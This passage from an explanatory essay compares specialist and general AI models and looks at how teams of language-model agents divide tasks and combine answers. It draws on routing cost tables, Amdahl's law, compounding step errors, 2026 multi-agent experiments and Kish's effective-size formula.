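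The participants had the idea they needed but did not connect it with the tumour. A system of specialists could make this connection harder, because the story might be in one model and the tumour problem in another. A router that classified the question as medical would have no basis for sending it to the military model. A general model can also miss the connection, but it has both the story and the tumour problem in the same weights.

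In May 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The question belongs to elementary geometry, but the model answered it with algebraic number theory, as Live in the Future's *An AI Just Disproved a Conjecture That 80 Years of Mathematicians Couldn't* explains. A router would probably have sent the question to a geometry specialist. Breadth may not have been the only reason the model succeeded, because most experts had believed the conjecture and had tried harder to prove it than to disprove it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that AI systems can "try all known methods" and persist for longer on unpromising routes without getting overwhelmed.

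### How a router picks a model

Drexler's router looked for the service whose description was closest to the request. A router can also learn from how well each model has done before. In the framework that Quirke and colleagues describe, programs called judges each score the models' answers for a particular quality, such as factual accuracy or legality.

1. The developer collects sample questions, runs every candidate model on them, and has the judges score the answers.
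2. The router trains on these scores until it can estimate, from a question alone, the probability *p* that each model will answer correctly.
3. When a new question arrives, the router makes this estimate for each model and looks up the cost *c* of using it.
4. If a correct answer is worth *V* to the user, the router picks the model with the highest value of *pV* − *c*.

Some routers instead call several models and choose among the finished answers. This gives them more information, but the user pays for every answer.

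Suppose the biologist has 1,000 questions, 600 about chemistry and 400 about other subjects. A general model answers 90% of both kinds correctly and costs 10 cents per question. A chemistry specialist costs 1 cent per question and answers 95% of the chemistry questions correctly, but only 40% of the others. The figures are invented, and the table ignores the small cost of running the router.

| Arrangement | Correct answers | Cost |
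|---|---|---|
| General model only | 900 | $100.00 |
| Specialist only | 730 | $10.00 |
| Both, with a perfect router | 930 | $46.00 |
| Both, with a router that misdirects 10% of each kind | 907 | $47.80 |
| Both, with a router that misdirects 20% of each kind | 884 | $49.60 |

A perfect router improves accuracy slightly and cuts cost by more than half. Most of the accuracy gain disappears if the router misdirects one question in ten. If it misdirects more than about 13%, the biologist would get more correct answers by ignoring the specialist, but would pay about twice as much.

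Routing errors do more harm when they send a question to the specialist. Sending a chemistry question to the general model lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points and costs an extra 9 cents, while sending a question about another subject to the chemistry specialist lowers accuracy by 50 points. The router should therefore favour the general model when the subject is uncertain. If a correct answer is worth $1, the rule in step 4 sends a question to the specialist only when the router estimates at least a 75% probability that it concerns chemistry. If a correct answer is worth $10, the threshold rises to 89%.

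A misdirected question can also be hard to notice, because a language model will usually answer even when the subject is outside its field. Some questions span more than one field. If the biologist asks whether a less toxic version of a molecule would still fall under a competitor's patent, a chemistry model and a legal model would each cover only part of the answer. A router that can pick only one of them will fail, so the system has to split the question between them or send it to a general model.

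Quirke and colleagues defend specialisation with an idea from the economist David Ricardo, who showed that two countries can gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. The argument works when the better producer is scarce. A company can copy its best model, but it may run short of computing power to run the copies. Ricardo's argument then supports using models that need less computing power, but it gives no reason to think that a set of specialists would be more capable than the best general model.

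The evidence from working routers is similar. RouteLLM, a router released in 2024 by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere, chose between GPT-4 and a cheaper general model. On one conversation test, it kept about 95% of GPT-4's score while sending GPT-4 only about 14% of the questions. But the cheaper model alone scored nearly 90% as high as GPT-4, so the router made up only about half of the difference. Quirke and colleagues also cite a long line of research in which sets of models beat single ones, though much of it is about combining several answers rather than choosing one model.

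### From AlphaFold and AlphaProof to general models

AlphaFold is the strongest example in favour of specialist models. Its developers designed both the network and the training around predicting protein structures, and it set a new standard of accuracy. The task suits a specialist unusually well because it has a fixed goal, a large collection of measured structures to learn from, and an output of positions in space rather than text. A general model that can call AlphaFold gains little by learning to predict protein structures itself.

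At the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, a general model outscored the previous year's specialised systems. In 2024, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems: AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini, Google's general model, solved five problems and scored 35 points, a gold-medal score. It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours.

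The problems were different in the two years and AI had improved in the meantime, so this was not a controlled comparison. The labels "specialist" and "general" also exaggerate the contrast, since AlphaProof was partly built from a language model and Google had given the 2025 version of Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning. Still, the result shows that a model can reach a very high level in one field without losing its ability in others, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the capacity argument.

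Google DeepMind kept using specialised tools. In May 2026 its AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Erdős and proved 44 other conjectures. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose the proofs and the specialised part, a program called Lean, checks them.

In 2023 Microsoft researchers compared GPT-4 with another language model, Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had additional medical training. GPT-4 had no such training, but with carefully designed prompts it scored higher on all nine sets of medical questions. This suggests that specialised training can matter less than starting with a stronger model. However, both models are now old and the questions were mostly multiple-choice, so the results provide little evidence about treating patients. Together, these cases favour specialists where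 the data or output are unlike text, and general models where the work is mostly language and reasoning.

### Which systems produced the 2026 mathematics results

The best-documented mathematical results involving AI in 2026 came from one general model, many copies of one general model, or a general model working with a mathematician. News reports often credited such results to "an AI".

The 10,000 agents that found September's proof about fluid motion all ran on the same internal OpenAI model, though the project also used other models. These agents were one of several groups, and OpenAI gave the groups different prompts. Some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, others tried to prove that it can break down, and OpenAI encouraged them to explore different approaches. It then used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. When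 a further-trained version of the model became available during the work, OpenAI switched the agents to it. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker general model, later translated the finished proof into Lean in 17 hours.

Anthropic's work on the Riemann zeta function, in August, had a similar structure on a smaller scale. The Riemann hypothesis concerns where this function equals zero, and mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts. An unreleased version of Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Anthropic reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas that all failed, then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 Claude subagents that explored ideas and checked one another's work.

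Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* credits the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available general model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes one model's solutions to problems about sphere packing, error-correcting codes, and the structure of groups. These results are strong evidence against the idea that each branch of mathematics needs its own model. At Sol's prices, the computing needed to find the solutions in OpenAI's paper would have cost about $2,000.

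A person and a model together proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. He describes having in mind two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding the work to the right place to use them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline of advances begins with a result that OpenAI announced in October, so one company's AI may have helped another's through ordinary publication. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. Nobody has tested this by rerunning the project without him, but his own account also gives him a substantial part in it.

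The pattern may not extend to every result. In October OpenAI released 706 results at once, and a batch that large could have come from any mix of single runs and groups. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a result discussed in GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). "An internal model" could mean one copy or many copies with the same weights.

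These results favour general models over specialists, at least in mathematics. But Belova and colleagues would expect general models to do well there, because mathematics already has the formal structure they want to build in other fields. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The case for specialists therefore remains more open in medicine or law than in mathematics.

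### What "specialised" means in a group of copies

Genewein and colleagues call the specialisation in today's groups "often superficial" in a discussion of whether division of labour could make AI improve itself. Among people, specialisation frees up time. They point out that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to farm and hunt for food. The time saved can support more specialists, so the gains can build on each other.

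Prompting copies of a general model to act as specialists saves very little on training. When a company hires a toxicologist, it gets knowledge that its other employees lack and would need years to acquire. A copy prompted to act as a toxicologist adds no such knowledge to the group, because the developer has already paid to train the model in toxicology along with everything else.

A prompt can still affect the work by directing a copy to one idea. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) follows one of the zeta subagents, called E2, for three and a half hours. The Claude in charge had assigned it an idea for limiting where the zeros could be. E2 found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way that its instructions had not suggested. It could leave its assigned speciality because the speciality came only from an instruction.

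Swapping two agents' instructions is a simple way to test how specialised they are. If a "chemist" and a "lawyer" run on the same weights, each can do the other's job equally well after they exchange prompts and documents, but a new prompt cannot turn AlphaFold into a lawyer. Of these, only AlphaFold is a specialist model in the sense that matters for the argument about capacity. The performance of a group of prompted copies cannot be evidence that specialists beat a general model, because every copy is the same general model.

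The difference between specialist and general models could shrink, because a specialist could start as a copy of a general model and end up with its own weights. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could train a copy for one job by replaying many lifetimes' worth of experience, run many instances of it while there is demand, and later halt them without losing anything. They consider it unclear whether this deeper specialisation will become an important source of progress.

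## Dividing a task among agents

A group of copies of a model has no more knowledge than a single copy, so any advantage has to come from how the group divides the work. Agents that work at the same time can finish sooner, each has less to keep track of, and one can check another's work. But someone has to split the task and combine the results, and the agents have to share information that a single agent would already have.

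### One run from start to finish

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe how a system built by their company, Isotopes AI, handled a small accounting job. The system had to match nine invoices from three suppliers with the payments in a set of expense records.

An orchestrator split the job into eight steps. Three steps each extracted the details from one supplier's invoices. The other five read the expense records, combined the invoices, reconciled different spellings of the suppliers' names, compared invoices with payments, and wrote up the result. The orchestrator also set out in advance what would count as success, and the system does not start work until a person approves the plan.

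The orchestrator then assigned the steps to agents. The three sets of invoices did not depend on one another, so agents could work on them at the same time. The agents wrote short programs to pull out the details, and a verifier compared the output with the criteria. The first attempts failed because invoice numbers were missing for the healthcare supplier, dates for the telecommunications supplier and totals for the cloud-computing supplier. The verifier sent the work back, and the agents needed four attempts for the healthcare supplier and two for each of the others. The system then merged the results and matched eight of the nine invoices. It correctly reported that the ninth, for $425, was awaiting payment.

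Such a run can go wrong at every stage, starting with the split. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that understand the overall goal but break it into steps that are incorrect, incomplete, badly ordered or wasteful. Later steps depend on earlier ones, and there are fewer ways to recover as the work goes on. If the orchestrator had left out the step of reconciling the suppliers' names, the system would have reported some paid invoices as unpaid even if every agent had done its own step perfectly.

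A bad assignment can make two agents do the same step while another step is left undone, or give one agent so much work that the rest have to wait for it. While they work, agents can overwrite one another's files or start a step before its inputs are ready.

Merging agents' results can hide disagreements between them. In an example from Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, one agent assumes that a company's financial year ends in December and another assumes March. Each returns a plausible total, but the orchestrator receives only the totals, not the assumptions behind them. A single agent could also pick the wrong month, but it would be more likely to use the same one throughout.

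Sending work back helps only if the verifier detects the fault and the next attempt is different. After repeated failures, Isotopes AI's system passes the problem to a person. The company reports that its internal checks caught more than 90% of errors before a user saw them, with an overhead of 38.6%. These figures describe the company's own product, and errors that nobody noticed are hard to count.

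### How much faster a team can be

The time a team can save depends on how much of the job has to happen in sequence. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours. Nine of those hours are independent work that can be divided among agents, and the other hour is planning and merging, which can't be divided. With 100 agents, the nine hours shrink to 5.4 minutes, so the whole job takes about 65 minutes, and the team is about nine times faster than one agent. Adding more agents can't reduce the total below an hour, so no team can be more than ten times faster.

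Amdahl's law, which comes from the study of computers with many processors, gives the general rule. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel on *n* agents, the job gets faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

The first term below the line is the sequential part, which stays the same however many agents there are.

| Share that can run in parallel | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Limit |
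|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 99.0 | 100 |

These figures are upper limits, because the law ignores the time that agents spend communicating. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins et al., 2026) compared the law's predictions with the performance of teams of up to five agents. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to complete twenty small programming tasks, such as writing the functions of a mathematics library. Eighteen of the tasks were independent in the most parallel version, while sixteen depended on one another in the most sequential version.

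When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the teams gained the most speed on the parallel version and almost none on the sequential one, as the law predicts. For five agents, the law limits the speedup to about 3.6 times on the parallel version and 1.2 times on the sequential one. Teams running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the limit even on the parallel version.

Teams that chose their own tasks did much worse. The median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at the same time and erased each other's work. They also rewrote files that a teammate had finished, and tried to write functions that depended on code that didn't exist yet.

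The self-organised teams sent more messages too. If every agent can talk to every other, *n* agents form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 agents form 10 pairs and 80 agents form 3,160. An orchestrator reduces this to one line of communication per agent. But with fixed assignments, faster agents could not take over work from a slow one. The typical wait for the slowest agent in each round was 2.64 seconds, compared with 1.42 seconds in teams that chose their own assignments.

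A team of agents can also use many more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, while saving little time. On the most sequential tasks, teams with fixed assignments finished only 1.13 times faster on average but used 5.8 times as many tokens. *SquidAgent* (2026) presents a scheduler designed to avoid this. It estimates how many tokens each stage of a job will use, then schedules that stage to run in parallel or in sequence. Across nine tasks, its average throughput was 2.2 times that of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

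Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, but people often use extra agents to attempt more. In the ten-hour example, 100 agents could spend the nine parallel hours on 900 hours' worth of independent work. Mieczkowski and colleagues point to a second rule, Gustafson's law, which covers jobs that grow with the team. OpenAI's search for the proof about fluid motion was closer to this case because its 10,000 agents tried many approaches at once. A very large swarm can therefore be worth running, but only on a problem with enough separate things to try.

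### How errors build up over many steps

A long task can fail even if every step is easy. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent, *n* steps all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. For 100 steps at 99% each, this is about 37%. If a check removes nine errors in ten, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the chance of completing all 100 rises to about 90%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same relationship to work out how long a task a model can complete. For a success rate *s*, the number of steps is:

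ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets a model complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. This calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake, but real models' accuracy changes over a long task, and they sometimes notice their own errors.

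A single agent's errors build up in the same way, so dividing a task does not create the problem, and it makes each step easier to check before the next one begins. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes this division to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one error in every thousand moves would have practically no chance of getting them all right.

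The researchers gave each move to a fresh agent that saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and collected the rest until one answer led by three votes. It completed the puzzle without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether the agents could carry out a plan reliably, not whether they could find one. The puzzle also divides unusually neatly into small steps of similar difficulty.

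Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that the same approach failed on a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. The models got most moves right almost every time, but they failed more than half the time on a few hard ones. Collecting more votes did not help, because the models tended to choose the same wrong move. One such step can ruin a long chain. If 99 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 40% of the time, the chance of completing all 100 is about 36%.

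The tiny steps made this worse, because an agent given only the current position cannot detect that an earlier move was wrong. Pushkin and Abbé's method has the model work out eight moves at a time whenever its first answers differ. With this method, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces on each side in 76% of attempts, while one-move agents failed. The method can still miss an error if all the first answers share it. But the result suggests that an orchestrator can divide a task too finely, leaving each agent with too little context to detect a mistake.

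### Which tasks gain from a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. The researchers, mostly from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement of agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents and teams the same instructions and tools, and matching computing budgets.

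They tested four kinds of team, usually with three working agents. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. A centralised team had an orchestrator that handed out work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also allowed some direct discussion between agents. For each set, the table shows how much the best and worst kinds of team changed the success rate compared with a single agent.

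| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Work in a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The financial tasks suited a team because they contained separate lines of research. One agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. With this arrangement, the average success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

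The steps in each Minecraft task had to happen in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two did nothing useful, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The computing budget was fixed, so messages between the agents used up computing that the team needed for planning.

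The average change across all the tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%, but results varied very widely. The best-supported pattern was that teams helped less when a single agent already did well, with a turning point at a single-agent success rate of around 45%. But a low score did not guarantee a gain. Single agents did about equally well on the financial and command-line tasks, yet only the financial tasks gained much from a team. As models improve, single agents should pass the turning point on more of today's tasks, though people will presumably also give teams harder ones.

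Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates based on the extra computing that coordination failures caused during a run, not counts of wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. On average, independent teams failed 63% of the tasks and single agents failed 53%. An orchestrator that checks each part of the work seems to limit errors, but the larger figures exaggerate its effect on the final result.

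The researchers used their data to build a formula for choosing an arrangement, and it picked the best one in 87% of the cases they had held back for testing. It did less well on three newer models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3. The formula predicted that hybrid teams would do best with all three, but they did not do best with any. The study also gave single agents at most ten rounds of work and used only 20 tasks each for software and the command line, so it is better evidence about small teams on short jobs than about swarms that run for days.

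Adding agents to a team does not always help either. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had up to eight copies of one model take turns discussing a question. With the larger models, accuracy tended to rise at first and then fall. Larger teams also had longer conversations, so the researchers repeated the test with filler text that kept the length constant, and the pattern remained. On algebra questions, for example, accuracy was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. But each team answered only 17 questions, three times each, so the drop from four agents to eight was a difference of four answers. The models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, are also old.

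### One agent against a team with equal computing

Teams of agents often use more computing than single agents, so it is hard to tell whether a better result comes from dividing the task or from the extra computing. Tran and Kiela, two Stanford researchers, addressed this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) by limiting the number of tokens a system could use for thinking. They tested questions that require several linked facts, such as where the architect of the museum that owns a certain painting was born. They compared one agent with five team designs, including teams that split the question into steps, had assigned roles or debated.

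With a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of the questions correctly on average, and the best team design answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams did better only with the smallest budget, 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning. Neither approach improved much beyond the first few thousand tokens.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write from *C*. The theorem says that the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the original material does:

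*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

If one agent reads a report and sends a summary to another, the second agent cannot recover a fact that the summary left out. An ideal reader would therefore do at least as well with the original as with the summary.

Real models can lose track of what matters in a long or confusing text. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text. When they replaced 30% of it with random tokens, the single agent still did better than a team that worked step by step, but at 70% the team did better. Deleting parts of the text did not give the team a clear advantage. Working in stages seems to help by making it easier to separate useful information from misleading information.

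With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the step-by-step team got wrong, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other possibilities, which sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent never considered. But it also strayed from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, it wrote down the right answer while thinking but didn't give it as its final answer.

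These results seem to conflict with the large gains that Kim and colleagues found on financial tasks, also with matched computing budgets. The results probably differ because the financial agents had to search for information in several places, while Tran and Kiela's agents worked only with text and had no tools. A team can gather more information than one agent has time to find, but when one agent already has all the information, passing it between agents tends to lose some of it.

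A comparison can also be fair without equal computing. Someone with a deadline may prefer a team that uses five times as much computing and finishes in half the time. A single agent would have taken longer than anyone would wait to do the work of OpenAI's 10,000 agents. Tran and Kiela's results are evidence against the claim that dividing a task by itself makes a model better at reasoning, but not against using more computing to get more work done.

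### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Searching for security flaws in software is close to ideal for a group of agents, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the others' work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects. The agents all received the same prompt, and each had its own virtual computer. They used a shared forum to coordinate and review each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new.

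The coordinating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. They found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. The group found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, roughly three times the independent agents' 3.2.

Much of this advantage came from where the agents could look. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core directories of each project, while the coordinating agents could search anywhere and found roughly half of their flaws outside the core. Within the core, the group found about 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable with the independent agents' rate. The independent agents found only 21 flaws, so chance could explain part of the remaining gap. The group's rate within the core is also slightly understated, because its 27 million tokens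 include those it spent outside the core.

Choosing where to search takes skill, and the coordinating agents could move to whichever code looked most promising. Anthropic did not test independent agents that had the same freedom but no forum, so the experiment cannot separate the value of coordination from the value of a wider search.

The coordinating group found over twelve times as many flaws as the independent agents but missed 9 of the 21 that those agents found, so a developer who wants to find as many flaws as possible has a reason to use both methods. The agents in the group also built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such specialisation to work better than uncoordinated searching in future.

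### Eighty agents building a game

In a second experiment, Anthropic gave swarms of agents a job whose parts depended heavily on one another. Each swarm had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each had 10 to 80 agents running on one of five Claude models. Some swarms received a general instruction to form teams and work together. Others received a list of roles, such as programming, artistic direction and testing, or had one agent act as chief executive and assign work to the rest.

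Programmers on a shared project usually write a change separately and then ask to merge it into the main version. If two changes alter the same lines in different ways, someone has to resolve the conflict before both can be merged. Anthropic measured what share of these requests the swarm of agents merged and how much the agents worked on each other's files.

With 80 agents, the swarm running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 876 merge requests and the one running on Opus 4.6 made 980, but both left most of them unresolved. Changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more, but mostly because each agent kept to its own files, which avoided conflicts but meant the agents hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of its changes while its agents worked on shared files.

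Identical agents can also be bad at dividing work, because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate copies of the project the same name.

All the games were bad, including those from the swarms that coordinated well. They ran at unplayable speeds, had baffling controls, and were very hard to learn. Giving the agents roles or a chief executive made little difference. The share of merged changes is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the finished game. Anthropic did not report how a single agent would have done on the same job, so the experiment does not show whether dividing the work made the games better or worse. Anthropic attributes the poor results partly to the models' lack of taste, and says that they still need considerable human direction for this kind of work.

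## Combining many answers, and whether a group can exceed its best member

Several agents can each attempt a whole task, rather than dividing it, and then combine their answers. A group that does this well can be right more often than any of its members. This requires members that make different mistakes or know different things, which is difficult to arrange with copies of one model.

### Voting, debate and pooling

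The simplest way to combine answers is to vote. Each agent answers alone, and a program picks the most common answer. Suppose three agents each answer two out of three questions correctly. If each gets a different question wrong, two of the three answers to each question are correct, so the group gets all three right. If they all get the same question wrong, the group does too, and it is no better than any one of them.

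The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, studied majority votes on questions with two possible answers. He showed that if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If voters are right 60% of the time, a majority of 5 is right about 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If they are right only 40% of the time, the effect reverses, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win even if most voters are wrong, because the wrong votes may be scattered. If 30 agents out of 100 give the right number and no wrong number gets more than 5 votes, the right number wins.

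In a debate, agents read each other's answers and reasoning, then revise their own. This can spread a good argument that only one agent found, which a vote would have discarded, but it can spread a persuasive mistake just as well.

Agents can also pool their evidence before anyone reaches a conclusion, which can produce an answer that no member would have given alone. A vote can only select an answer that some member already gave, so if each of four agents has one clue and the answer follows only from all four, a vote will find it only by luck.

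### How many independent opinions a group has

Condorcet's result depends on independence, and survey researchers have long had to deal with the lack of it. Ten people from one household tell a pollster less about a country than ten people from different households. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 corrects for this. If the correlation between any two members' errors is *r*, then a group of *N* members has an effective size of:

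*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

A correlation of 0 means that one agent's mistake gives no clue about whether another will make one, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. If each of *N* independent estimates has variance *v*, their average has variance *v*/*N*. If every pair instead has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) times as large. The effective size is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance.

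With 100 agents and a correlation *r* of 0.2, the effective size is 100/20.8, or about 5. A billion such agents would also count as about 5, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/*r*. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with the correlation between errors replacing the fraction of work that must be done sequentially.

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Limit |
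|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If each of 100 agents is right 60% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, a majority vote will be right roughly 68% of the time, compared with 98% if their errors were independent. But this calculation applies only to agents that answer the same question. Similar habits do much less harm when agents search different parts of a program for flaws.

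### The Ringelmann law

The correlation need not stay the same as a group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, proposed a law that allows for this. They named it after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who found that people pulling a load together each pull less hard than they would alone. The law replaces the fixed correlation with one that depends on team size:

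*r* = *c*/*N*ᵝ

The number *c* sets the general level of correlation, and *β* sets how quickly the correlation falls as the team grows. If *β* is 0, the correlation stays constant and the effective size cannot exceed 1/*c*. If *β* is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With a *β* of 0.25, doubling the effective size of a large team takes about 16 times as many agents. The effective size grows in proportion to the team only if *β* is 1 or more.

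To estimate the two numbers, Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of up to 30 copies of a model, usually Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The teams answered 724 hard multiple-choice questions, 198 graduate-level science questions and 1,017 word problems with numerical answers. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice. Before each revision, it read the other copies' answers in the debate condition, only its own previous answer in the self-correction condition, and answers to unrelated questions in the placebo condition.

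The researchers calculated effective size mainly from the spread of a team's final answers. It is 1 when the team agrees completely and 2 when the team splits evenly between two answers. They then chose the values of *c* and *β* that best matched the results. When they estimated these values only from teams of two, three and five agents, the law predicted the results for teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5.5%, compared with 32.2% for a simpler formula.

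Debate made the agents much more alike on the word problems. Thirty agents that debated had an effective size of about 1.8, compared with about 6 for thirty that only corrected themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed so closely before any discussion that their effective size could not exceed about 1.2, which left little variety for debate to remove.

On the word problems, debate improved accuracy slightly less than self-correction did. Accuracy started at about 10% and rose by 18.2 percentage points with self-correction and 16.4 points with debate, so most of the apparent benefit of debate came from reconsidering the question. Debate also used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens for each effective agent.

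Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the loss of variety with a simple model of conformity. Suppose an agent in the minority has a 10% chance of adopting the most common answer each time it sees a colleague who gave that answer. If it sees four such colleagues in each of three rounds, it has about twelve chances to conform, and only 28% (0.9¹²) of the original disagreement remains. Seeing two colleagues in each of six rounds would have the same effect. The experiments roughly matched this prediction, though less well when the agents had only one round of discussion. Having each agent read fewer colleagues' answers therefore preserves disagreement only if the discussion is also short.

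Mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral models in teams helped more, raising the ceiling on effective size from 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions, from 1.2 to 1.8 on the science questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems. *β* stayed near 0, so the mixed teams still had a ceiling, although the paper's abstract describes the result as an escape from it.

Agents that all find the right answer count as one, so a low effective size is not always a bad sign. One of the stronger models answered 87% of the multiple-choice questions correctly by itself, and five copies of it had an effective size of 1.02 after a debate. Much of that agreement came from the copies all being right. The researchers therefore also measured whether agents got the same questions right and wrong. By that measure, the teams that corrected themselves on the word problems had a ceiling too, so part of their larger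 effective size came from a wider variety of wrong answers.

Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and every question had a set answer. The results are good evidence about voting and debate among small models, but much weaker evidence about large models that use tools and work for days.

### When agents make the same choices

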